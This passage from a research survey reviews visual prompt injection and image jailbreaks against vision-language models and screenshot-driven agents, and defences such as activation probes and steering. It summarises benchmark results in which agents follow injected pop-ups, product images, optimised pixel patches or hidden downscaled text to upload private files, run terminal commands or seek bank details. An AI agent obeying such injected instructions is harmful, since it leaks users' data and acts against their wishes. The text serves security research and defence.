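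A model with no safety-relevant understanding of images couldn't have produced this separation. In Gemma 3 the offset points towards refusal rather than away from it, which also makes the simplest version of the activation-shift account less plausible. The effect of such a shift on refusal seems to depend on the model.

### Separating text, scene and layout

Jailbreak images usually differ in their words, scenes and arrangement at once, so comparing the success of two attacks doesn't show which of these matters. Chen and colleagues built pairs of images that were meant to differ in only one property, with the same harmful instruction in both. They tested 313 harmful prompts on five models, and attributed a difference in success to a property only if no other measured property had changed.

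To test the effect of scenes, the researchers used images divided into twelve tiles, three with parts of the written request and nine with generated scenes. The scenes related to the request in one version and were shuffled among requests in the other, which kept the overall set of scenes the same. Shuffling lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 points but had no significant effect on the other four models.

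In a test of layout, the grid and the written tiles stayed fixed while the number of different scenes varied from one to three to nine. The attack success rate on Gemma-3-4B was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. On Qwen3-VL-8B it rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce. These results are evidence against the idea that a cluttered image distracts the model from safety, although the test covers only the variety of scenes, not the number of tiles.

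Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments on the number of tiles had a serious flaw, because the written request was visible only in some versions. Success on Gemma rose by 46 points between the versions with the fewest and the most tiles. Visible text may well explain much of that increase, but the number of tiles and the image's fine detail changed too. The researchers therefore leave the role of layout unresolved, and their study doesn't isolate the effect of printed words either.

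The one clean result needs some caution. Two automatic judges can disagree by about 10 points on these success rates, so an effect of 11.9 points isn't much larger than the uncertainty about what counts as success. On Gemma, two similar images that the researchers rendered differently had success rates 19 points apart, a larger gap than the effect of matching the scenes. The shuffled scenes were also still harmful, though on a different subject, so the scene effect may have arisen because they made Qwen more cautious instead of removing something that helped the attack.

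Either way, Qwen's response depended on how the scenes related to the request, so the model must have connected what the pictures showed with what the text asked. That connection helped the attack in this case, so understanding an image's meaning does not automatically trigger refusal.

### Shared meaning and shared refusal

Li and colleagues searched for individual neurons that drive refusal, to find out whether harmful text and harmful images trigger the same refusal mechanism. They shortlisted neurons whose activity distinguished refused requests from answered ones. They then set each neuron to its average value on safe requests and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of beginning a refusal. They kept a neuron only if its effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they switched off the neurons they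 had found and searched again, for up to three rounds.

With typed requests, the search identified 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Switching them off lowered refusal of direct harmful requests by 43 points on average, and refusal of harmful pictures with the neutral typed request by 20 points, even though the search had used no pictures. So refusing a harmful picture depends partly on the neurons involved in refusing typed requests. A separate search using harmful pictures found only 0 to 9 neurons per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect on new pictures.

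In some models, the ablation mainly removed standard refusal phrases and left the decision to refuse in place, so it is uncertain how much of the refusal mechanism is shared. Li and colleagues also report that text safety occupies about five directions in the activations and visual safety at least 50. The evidence for the text figure is weak because the effect of removing text directions levelled off while it was still small. Removing five from Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusals by only 5 points, compared with 1 point for random directions.

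These results fit best with models that share meaning between images and text but share refusal only in part. Some of the refusal mechanism seems to be shared, because neurons found with typed requests also affect how models respond to harmful pictures, and directions derived from text separate safe pictures from unsafe ones. But models refuse dangerous scenes much less often than printed requests, even when they can recognise the danger, so the sharing seems incomplete. Models treat printed requests most like typed ones, probably because they turn them into much the same words. Optimised pixel patterns provide little evidence either way, since they can work without conveying any meaning.

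## Attacks on agents that act on screenshots

A jailbreak succeeds once the model writes the forbidden answer. For a visual prompt injection against an agent to succeed, the model's answer must produce a click or keystroke that changes something the attacker cares about, such as a file or an order. An agent can therefore be fooled by an injection without doing any harm, and studies that measure success at different stages report very different rates for much the same weakness.

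### Where an injection can fail

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of a web agent's loop into four stages. First, the agent's software takes a screenshot and, in many designs, numbers the links and buttons that the model can choose from. The model then writes a response, perhaps explaining that listing 21 is the best match and that it will click it. A separate program keeps the command ("click 21") and discards the explanation. Finally, the browser looks up element 21 and clicks it.

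The injection can fail at any of these stages. Scrolling, cropping or shrinking may remove the banner from the screenshot or blur its words. The model may read the words but continue the user's task. It may write that it should open the link but leave out a valid command, in which case nothing happens. A valid command can still miss the button or be blocked by a login page. Changes in element numbering also cause failures, because the attacker's product may be element 21 on one visit and element 8 on the next. When Han and colleagues tested an earlier attack that pushes the model towards one fixed command, it succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

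The more steps a malicious task has, the less likely the agent is to complete it. If the task takes n actions and the agent gets each one right with probability p, the chance of finishing is pⁿ, or about 60% for p = 0.95 and ten actions. A long user task can help the attacker, though, because if the banner stays on the screen, it appears in every screenshot the model processes. If the model follows its instructions with probability q each time, the chance that it does so at least once in k screenshots is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, or about 40% for q = 0.05 and ten screenshots.

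Both formulas assume that the steps are independent, but they often aren't. Han and colleagues altered the pixels of product photographs and profile pictures, without adding words, so that a web agent called SeeAct would pick the attacker's listing. It did so in 90.0% of cases, and in 86.9% it also completed the purchase, booking or hire. Most of the remaining failures came from pages that didn't load, pop-ups and login requirements. The user had already asked the agent to buy something, so once it picked the wrong item, it only had to finish the user's task to complete the attack.

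### VPI-Bench

VPI-Bench, which Cao and colleagues published in 2025, contains 306 cases on replicas of five services. The malicious text appears in pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC pages, in chat messages on Messenger and in emails. It asks the agent to do things like upload a private file, send personal data or run commands on the user's computer. In 219 cases the target is a computer-use agent, which controls the whole machine and sees it through screenshots. The other 87 target browser agents, which work only within web pages. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the malicious task, and the second is the percentage in which it completed the task:

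| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
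| Browser, GPT-4o | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

The paper's headline rates are 51% for computer-use agents (Claude Sonnet 3.5 on Messenger) and 100% for browser agents (Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Amazon).

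The browser agents' results are weak evidence about injection through images, because the malicious text was also in the page's code, which these agents can read. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, attempted the malicious task in every pop-up case on all three sites, presumably without seeing the pop-ups as images. The two computer-use agents are a better test because they work from screenshots.

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Both tasks require reading the emails, so reading can't explain the gap. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something seems more plausible to an agent that is already writing messages.

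The computer-use agents also recognised some attacks more often than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified the pop-up as an attack about two-thirds of the time on Booking and the BBC, while both Claude models did so in fewer than 16% of the email cases. A pop-up asking for a bank document is out of place on a news site, but people often ask for documents by email.

UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate computers, attempted 78.95% of the malicious tasks on Amazon and 70% on Messenger but completed none. It often clicked in the wrong place or described buttons that weren't there.

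A system prompt telling four of the agents to ignore on-screen instructions that didn't fit the user's request had no reliable effect. Attack rates fell on some platforms and rose on others. Cao and colleagues credit Claude's training against injections and a protective layer in Anthropic's computer-use framework with keeping the computer-use agents' completion rates below 60%.

That comparison is weak. Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted far fewer malicious tasks as a computer-use agent than as a browser agent on Amazon, but more than twice as many on Messenger. The two settings also involve different malicious tasks and inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protective layer.

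### The same pop-ups with newer models

All the models in the table now have successors. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports 25 runs each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a sample of the VPI-Bench cases. The agents started on the attacker's task in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 with emails or chat messages. Neither model typed in any private data.

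These results suggest a big improvement on pop-ups and a smaller one on messages, but 50 runs is a small sample. Saban counted a visit to an outside site such as Google Drive as a start, and the real login page stopped the agents there, so the runs don't show how much further they would have gone. The agents received the page's text along with the screenshot.

Their resistance may also be specific to web pages. In Saban's tests of coding agents, the most effective malicious instruction files worked 100% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% on GPT-5.4.

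Small open models are still easy targets. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, reran the VPI-Bench pop-ups on a browser agent using Qwen3-VL-8B. It attempted the malicious task in 98.8% of 171 runs and completed it in 35.1%. Almost all of the difference came from one kind of step:

| Malicious task | Completed |
|---|---|
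| Upload a file | 59 of 63 |
| Upload a file, then delete it | 0 of 54 |
| Upload a file, then edit it | 1 of 54 |

The agent nearly always submitted the attacker's form, but it almost never managed to delete or edit the file in Google Drive afterwards. The malicious tasks failed because the agent lacked one skill, not because small errors accumulated over many steps. An equally obedient but more capable agent would complete far more of them.

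Zhang and colleagues also built a new set of pop-ups that make no openly malicious request. The pop-ups imitate ordinary notices, such as a session timeout or a check that the visitor is human, and their button leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file. The researchers recorded whether the agent reached the attacker's page (diversion), whether it interacted with that page (engagement) and whether it typed into the login form, granted the permission or requested the file (compromise). For a screenshot-only agent using Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 93.3% for diversion, 93.3% for engagement and 92.0% for compromise. The rates barely fell between stages because each attack took only a step or two.

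A browser agent using the same model had a compromise rate of 89.3%. It received a list of the page's buttons along with the screenshot, but the pop-up's message appeared only in the screenshot. These results therefore show better than VPI-Bench's that injections in pixels can work on browser agents.

They are less clear evidence that the agent confuses data with instructions. A person booking a hotel might also click through a notice about an expired session, because real sites show such notices. The agent's mistake was trusting a fake notice, which a model could do even if it kept the page's text completely separate from the user's request.

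### Patches that carry commands without words

An attacker doesn't necessarily need legible text. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a 700-by-500-pixel picture on a web page and adjusted its pixels until a particular model responded to the screenshot with a chosen terminal command. The changes were small, at most about 32 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. They combined 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two kinds of web page and four harmless user tasks, which made 120 cases for each of five open models.

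They measured attack success at three points. T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the complete target command. TAPR is the share in which the agent's software recognises the output as the target action of opening a terminal and entering the command. E2E-ASR is the share in which a check of the computer afterwards finds the intended change, such as the copied key.

| Model | Command in output (T-ASR) | Recognised as the action (TAPR) | Computer changed (E2E-ASR) |
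|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Of the attacks, 507 passed the first check, 282 the second and 122 the third. If every attack that passed a check had also passed the earlier ones, 56% of the commands became valid actions, and 43% of those actions changed the computer.

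The first drop may come mostly from the switch from offline to live testing, rather than from how the software interprets the output. Liu and colleagues appear to have measured T-ASR offline and the other two rates in live runs. A live browser renders, crops and compresses the page slightly differently, which could have weakened the patch before the model wrote anything. Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes, while UI-TARS produced the right command every time offline but clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions when it ran live.

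The tests also favoured the attacker, because the researchers optimised each patch against the model they then attacked, and every user task already required the agent to open a terminal.

One of these patches worked in 11 of 12 attempts at the position where the researchers had optimised it, but failed in all 96 attempts at eight other positions around that point. A printed sentence stays readable when it moves across the page, so the model can't have been reading the patch in the ordinary way. The attack must have depended on how the picture's pixels lined up with the rest of the input, perhaps including the boundaries between the patches into which the model divides an image.

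An optimised picture might still produce image tokens that resemble those for a printed command, and the OCR heads might then copy the command into the output. Or the picture might influence the output through different heads. Switching off the OCR heads while the model processes a working patch would help distinguish these possibilities, but Liu and colleagues didn't look inside the models.

### One region of a trusted page

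An advertiser on a real shopping site usually controls only a small rectangle of the page. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *MIRAGE*, using 163 tasks from a collection of real web pages. The attacker could change only one region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot, and tried to make the agent choose a particular next action, such as clicking a button in the advertisement.

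The researchers used an image generator, followed by small pixel changes, to make a picture that looked like ordinary web content but steered the model. They also tried legible text in the same region, both as a plain instruction and as one that told the agent to ignore its context. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's exact action and page element. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, it shows success in the agent's single prediction step:

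| Agent and model | Plain text | Text with "ignore the context" | MIRAGE picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 6.0% | 4.9% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 11B | 8.6% | 7.9% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.0% | 27.0% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.7% | 44.2% | 98.5% |

The pictures worked far better than the text, but the comparison is uneven. Dai and colleagues had full access to each model's internals and used about an hour of computation on each picture, whereas the text attacks were fixed templates. The tests mostly used stored screenshots and measured a single action, so they don't show whether the attack would keep working through a long task. People rarely noticed the pictures. When participants were shown pairs of screenshots, they chose the MIRAGE version as the malicious one in only 22 of 300 comparisons.

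Dai and colleagues explain the effect as a collapse of attention. The attention weights from any one position add up to 1, so a picture that attracts more attention leaves less for the rest of the page. If token i has raw score sᵢ, its share is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If ten tokens have equal scores, each gets 10% of the attention. If one token's score rises by 4, its share rises to about 86%, and the other nine get about 1.6% each.

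The arithmetic shows that a small region could dominate the model's attention, but not that this causes the attack. The researchers report that attention moved towards the altered region, but this could also happen if the picture worked for another reason. They didn't limit the attention to see whether the attack stopped, as Hufe and colleagues did with CLIP's text heads. More attention to the advertisement also doesn't explain why the agent clicked one particular button.

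*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* describes an attack more closely related to shared representations of images and text. The attack targets shopping agents that have a price limit, altering the picture of an expensive product so that a CLIP-type encoder places it closer to the region for low-cost goods. This weakens the link between the picture and the written price. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on models that the researchers had full access to. In a simplified one-step test, it also worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35–41% of the time. It makes an agent misjudge a product rather than obey a new instruction, so it is closer to the "iPod" label than to the banner.

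### Readable text in product images

*AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses legible words and needs no access to the target model's internals. The attacker is a dishonest seller who can change only their own product pictures and descriptions. An automatic search chooses how the text looks, balancing how well other models can read it against how noticeable it is to people. A second system revises the wording using feedback from earlier attempts. On a benchmark of shopping, classified-advertisement and forum tasks, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 45% of the time, compared with 23% for an earlier pixel-based method. When the attacker could change both the pictures and the page's text, the rates were 68% and 26% respectively.

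The earlier method, AgentAttack, never got the agent to report a particular wrong email address. It optimised its pixel changes on CLIP, and they didn't transfer to GPT-4o well enough to convey an exact string of characters. Printed words can convey an exact string to almost any model that can read text in images, so they are more practical for an attacker who can't inspect the target model.

However, in these tests the model that ran the agent first wrote a caption for each picture, and the captions went into the agent's prompt as text. An instruction in an image could therefore also reach the agent as text, as with the OCR transcripts that made Qwen3-VL-8B more likely to follow instructions. The 45% success rate is for the whole agent, including its captions, so it may overstate how likely GPT-4o is to follow instructions that it sees only in an image.

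Phone apps contain similar text from strangers, such as posts and reviews. A separate project also called *MIRAGE* (2026) added injections to user content in ten apps and found all five agents it tested vulnerable. How realistic an injection looked didn't predict whether it worked.

### Demonstrations with the text only in pixels

Cao and colleagues assume that the user isn't watching, because most people would notice the attack's pop-ups. Researchers have since shown that a model can read an instruction that is nearly invisible to a person. Zhang and colleagues cite the original accounts of three such demonstrations.

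In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits made pictures in which an instruction appears only after the shrinking, so a user can inspect the original carefully and not see it. A filter on the page's code can't detect the instruction either, because it exists only as pixels.

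In October 2025, the browser maker Brave reported a weakness in Comet, a competing browser with a built-in AI assistant. An attacker can hide faint text in a web page, which reaches the assistant when it processes a screenshot.

In the third demonstration, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Clusmann and colleagues put small or low-contrast instructions into medical images that vision-language models were interpreting for cancer care. No web page was involved, so the models could have got the instructions only from the pixels.

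All three were controlled demonstrations by researchers, not attacks by criminals. They show that an attacker doesn't need to put the instruction in page code, but they don't show how often such attacks would succeed against current agents.

### Behaviour as evidence about mechanism

None of these benchmarks recorded which features or heads were active during an attack. The same click on the banner could result from features that respond to words in both images and text, from shared heads that copy the words, or from a route specific to images.

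Comparing the same words as text and as an image narrows the possible explanations slightly. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep a memory between sessions, compared the two using Claude Haiku 5.5. In one example, a note marked the lowest-scoring product as the team's preference. The agent adopted the injected content in 96 of 240 cases when it was in an image, 102 when it was typed and 6 when it was absent.

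The near-tie between image and text contrasts with *Render Before Reading*, where rendering greatly reduced the success of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5. The models and injections differ. A note about the team's preferences reads as information, which a model is supposed to take from a page, so it may work without the authority that typed commands have.

In one VPI-Bench run, UI-TARS opened a message asking for the user's bank details. It wrote that this was important and that it should check its notes for the account number, though it never did. The stranger's request had become part of the agent's written plan. Researchers could test whether the written plan matters by deleting it before the agent continues. If the agent then returned to the user's task, the attack would depend on the plan. If it still looked for the account number, the image tokens or the model's other activations would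 be enough to sustain the attack.

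## Detecting and steering instruction-following from activations

UI-TARS planned to look up the user's account number because a stranger had asked for it. The same request would have been ordinary coming from the user, and many injected requests are even more ordinary, such as opening a link or recommending a product. A defence that steers a model towards refusal will miss most of them because they aren't harmful in themselves. Removing the directions a model uses to read text in images would stop more attacks, but it would also stop a shopping agent from reading prices.

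These requests are attacks only because of who wrote them, so a more useful signal would be whose instruction the model is following. Most related work uses text alone, but in *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal in models that take images, video or audio, and based a defence on it.

### Two instructions with two right answers

Lu and colleagues needed examples in which the user and the attacker ask for different things and each request has a known answer. They added an instruction to each item in existing collections of questions about pictures, videos and sound recordings. For pictures, they attached a white block with the instruction in black text to the left or right side. For videos, they inserted a three-second clip of a similar block at the start, in the middle or at the end. For audio, they inserted a synthetic voice reading the instruction aloud. The additions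 don't cover the original material, so a model that ignores the instruction can still answer the user.

The training sets have 10,312 image examples, 18,536 video examples and 8,107 audio examples. In training, the injected tasks are general requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. In validation, they are classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. In the final test, the attacker always asks the model to print a string of ten random characters. The user's questions stay similar throughout, to simulate a developer who knows what users ask for but not what attackers will try.

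To train a probe, the researchers ran the model twice on each attacked input, once with the right answer to the user's question appended and once with the right answer to the attacker's. They recorded the activation a at the last token in every layer and trained a linear probe on it:

score = w · a + b

A positive score means the model is following the attacker, and a negative score means it is following the user. The probes were almost 100% accurate at most layers of Qwen2-VL-7B (images and video) and Kimi-Audio-7B (audio).

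The researchers then steered the models along w as they generated each token. Steering away from the attacker's side made the models answer more of the users' questions and follow fewer injected instructions, and steering toward it did the reverse. The effect was strong in layers 8 to 18 in all three modalities. Strong enough steering stopped the models from following any injected instructions on the validation data, but steering too strongly also damaged their answers to the user.

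Lu and colleagues then trained another probe with its w at right angles to the original, and a third at right angles to both. In every modality, at least two of the probes were more than 95% accurate. They conclude that a subspace with several directions carries the distinction, rather than just one direction. This is useful because some directions do more damage than others to the model's other abilities, so a developer can look for a better mixture. But the result doesn't show that the model has several separate mechanisms, because an activation contains thousands of numbers, and a difference as large as the one between two unrelated answers could easily show up in many of them.

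### Detection, steering and a final check

ARGUS runs in three stages within one pass through the model. In the image version, a separate probe at layer 6 checks whether the input contains an injection. ARGUS intervenes only if the probe detects one, in which case it steers layer 13 while the model writes its answer. At layer 20, a probe of the original kind checks the last token, and if the model still seems to be following the attacker's instructions, ARGUS replaces the answer with a stock refusal.

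The steering direction is a weighted mixture of the perpendicular directions. Lu and colleagues chose the weights by gradient descent to maximize the probability of the correct answer to the user's question on attacked inputs. They then trained a new probe along this direction, and the next step uses that probe's w and b.

ARGUS steers the first token of the answer with a fixed strength. For later tokens it calculates the smallest sufficient strength:

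α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

a′ = a − αw

Here τ is a safety margin that puts the steered activation well inside the user's side. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and a = (1, 0.5). The score is 3 + 2 = 5, on the attacker's side. With τ = 5, the strength α is (5 + 5)/25 = 0.4. Moving by −0.4w = (−1.2, −1.6) gives a′ = (−0.2, −1.1), and the new score is −0.6 − 4.4 = −5. If the original score had been −5 or lower, α would have been zero.

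The scaling is easy to get wrong because the paper's main text introduces steering with a unit vector, but the formula works only with w itself, which the appendix uses in its derivation. A strength of 0.4 along a unit vector would lower the score by 0.4 × 5 = 2, to 3, which is still on the attacker's side. The paper also describes the margin as an average distance from the boundary between the two sides but uses it as a score. The score and the distance differ by a factor of ‖w‖, so the score of −5 in the example is only one unit from the boundary.

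### ARGUS against simpler defences

On the 1,000 test images, Lu and colleagues compared ARGUS with five other defences on Qwen2-VL-7B. An attack succeeded if the attacker's string appeared in the answer:

| Defence | Obeys the attacker | Correct for the user, attacked | Correct for the user, no attack | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | – |
| General warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
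| Request to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2 ms |
| Random noise added to the image | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 ms |
| Training the model to prefer the user | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 0 ms |
| Removing the text with an image editor | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12,885 ms |
| ARGUS without the final check | 4.3% | 46.4% | 49.6% | 3 ms |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

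ARGUS cut the rate at which the model followed the attacker's instructions from 25.1% to 0.1%. It also raised the rate of correct answers to the user from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% the model achieves without an attack. Without the final check, the model followed the attacker 4.3% of the time. The check removes nearly all of these cases by refusing to answer, so it doesn't increase the number of correct answers the user gets.

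Image editing did slightly better than ARGUS under attack but took almost 13 seconds per picture. It also did better with another model, InternVL3.5-8B, which answered the user correctly 64.1% of the time under attack, compared with 59.7% with ARGUS. But editing pictures that contained no injection lowered that model's accuracy from 65.5% to 57.2%, while ARGUS left it at 65.3%. Part of ARGUS's advantage on these pictures comes from its detector, because ARGUS acts only when the detector fires, whereas the researchers edited every picture. Editing only the pictures that the detector flags might give the best accuracy, if the delay is acceptable.

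Asking the model to ignore instructions in the image made the attack work more often. Lu and colleagues suspect that the warning draws the model's attention to the injected text.

Obedience also fell from 28.2% to 0.1% for video and from 12.6% to 0.0% for audio. With audio, however, the rate of correct answers to the user was only 58.0%, compared with 65.7% without an attack.

### What the probes detect

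Lu and colleagues conclude from the accuracy of their probes that models know which instruction they are following. The design doesn't quite support this, because the researchers recorded the activation after appending one of the two answers. The probe could be detecting something about the answer itself, such as whether it fits the user's question.

The probe can't be relying only on the style of the Alpaca answers, because it also worked on the validation tasks, where the attacker's answer is a short label such as "positive". But "positive" is an odd reply to most questions about a picture. A control would append the same reply to an input with no injection. If the probe still classified the model as following an attacker, it would be detecting the mismatch between question and reply, not which of two instructions the model followed.

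The steering results are better evidence, because the model wrote its own answers in those tests and shifting its activations along the direction changed which instruction it followed. The tests did not include a comparison with random directions of the same size. Random damage could explain why the model followed the attacker less often, but it is unlikely to make the model answer the user correctly more often, or to have the opposite effect when the direction is reversed.

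The test is narrow. Every attack uses plain black text on a white block to request the same kind of output, and the user always asks a question about the media. The test includes nothing like an agent choosing where to click on a crowded page. The attacks were also not adapted to the defence.

The detection probe may simply detect a white block of text, which appeared beside every attacked picture and no clean one. This could explain why it made no mistakes on the test set, a result that appears even better than the steering stage's. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found the same problem in a similar detector for web agents in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They added banners with injected instructions to screenshots from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, and trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its AUC was 0.998. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked example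 scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues then kept each banner's position, font and colour but changed its content, and reused the same probe:

| Content of the banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary interface instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
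| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacted as strongly to gibberish as to an attack, so it mainly detected the presence of a banner with characters on the page. It scored the malicious banner above the ordinary instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may also have been somewhat sensitive to meaning. However, the researchers wrote only five ordinary instructions and tested only 20 browsing sessions. The labels also recorded whether a banner was present, not whether the model obeyed it.

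A real shop page has banners and blocks of text even when nobody is attacking. If ARGUS's detector works the same way, it would fire on most pages, and the steering would run almost all the time.

### Directions from another modality

ARGUS works on images, video and audio, but Lu and colleagues trained separate probes for each modality and never tested a direction from one in another. The audio direction comes from a different model, so it can't be swapped with the other two. The image and video directions both come from Qwen2-VL-7B, so swapping them would be an easy experiment.

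Even a successful exchange would be weak evidence that image tokens and typed tokens share features. ARGUS steers the model while it writes its answer, which is text whatever the input was. A direction for "following the attacker" could be the same across input types at that point because the model has already turned the picture, video or speech into a plan for what to write.

Li and colleagues tested transfer by training a probe on injections in the page's code and in the text returned by tools, then applying it to the visible banners. The AUC was 0.512, no better than guessing. This is weak evidence against a shared representation of injected instructions, because the text probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771 on their own kind of data. A classifier given four simple numbers, including how much longer the injection had made the prompt, separated the same text examples perfectly. A probe that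 had partly learned to detect extra length would fail on banners, which add almost no tokens.

Steering vectors can transfer between text and images in some models. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they wrote 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences in activation to get a text vector. They made image vectors in the same way from edited pairs of pictures. They added the text vector while the model generated images, and the image vector while it generated text.

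In the middle layers of UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model, the text vectors had on average 84% as much effect on pictures as the image vectors did. The image vectors had 74% as much effect on writing as the text vectors did. Emotion transferred best, while left and right hardly transferred at all. Concepts generally transferred better when their text and image vectors pointed in similar directions.

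These results are much more favourable to shared directions than those from LLaVA-NeXT, where text vectors steered image tokens no better than random ones. UniAR may differ because it produces images as well as reading them, and because its image tokens come from an encoder trained to align with language. The concepts tested were things like mood, age and size, so none of these experiments shows that a direction for obeying a typed injection also controls obedience to one printed in an image.

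### Noticing an injection and following it

Detectors for typed injections are older, and some have better controls. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, studied what they call task drift in six language models, using text only. They recorded the activation of the last token after the model had received only the user's task, then again after it had also received an outside document. The probe works on the difference:

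Δ = a(task and document) − a(task alone)

Δ should follow one pattern when the document only supplies information, which leaves the task unchanged, and a different pattern when the document contains another task. A linear probe reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on all six models. Although it was trained on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, it still detected malicious ones. This supports the researchers' view that the source of an instruction matters and its harmfulness doesn't.

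They also checked whether the probe responds to any question in a document. In one test, the injected version asked the model to answer a question about the text. In the clean version, the same question was part of the prose, as when a writer raises a question the reader may have and then answers it. In the smallest model, the AUC rose from 0.577 at layer 7 to 0.997 by layer 23, so at later layers the probe can distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that is only part of the text.

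But the signal was about as strong when the model ignored the injected task as when it carried it out, so a drift detector can show that a second task is present but not whether the model is following it.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found a similar gap in text-only agents. They trained probes on eight models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes' AUCs were between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. Yet several of the models still obeyed many injections. They also examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B received an injection and the probe detected it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but then took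 an action that did nothing to avoid it. In another 30.9%, its reasoning never mentioned the risk.

Their defence, AGRI, tries to connect the signal to the action. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, AGRI starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections, and it keeps doing so for the next three turns. The model then continues from there. On difficult tasks from AgentDojo, the results included these:

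| Defence | Qwen3-8B: attacks / tasks | GPT-oss-20B: attacks / tasks | Qwen3.5-27B: attacks / tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% / 65.6% | 44.0% / 70.6% | 34.6% / 92.4% |
| Reminder after every tool result | 18.2% / 68.0% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 0.1% / 89.0% |
| AGRI on every turn | 3.6% / 54.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% |
| AGRI when the probe fires | 2.9% / 69.1% | 7.0% / 66.8% | 0.0% / 89.7% |

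The "attacks" figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and the "tasks" figure is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack. The probe mainly protects performance on ordinary tasks, since the passage stops about as many attacks when it is always present. On Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder did almost as well as AGRI.

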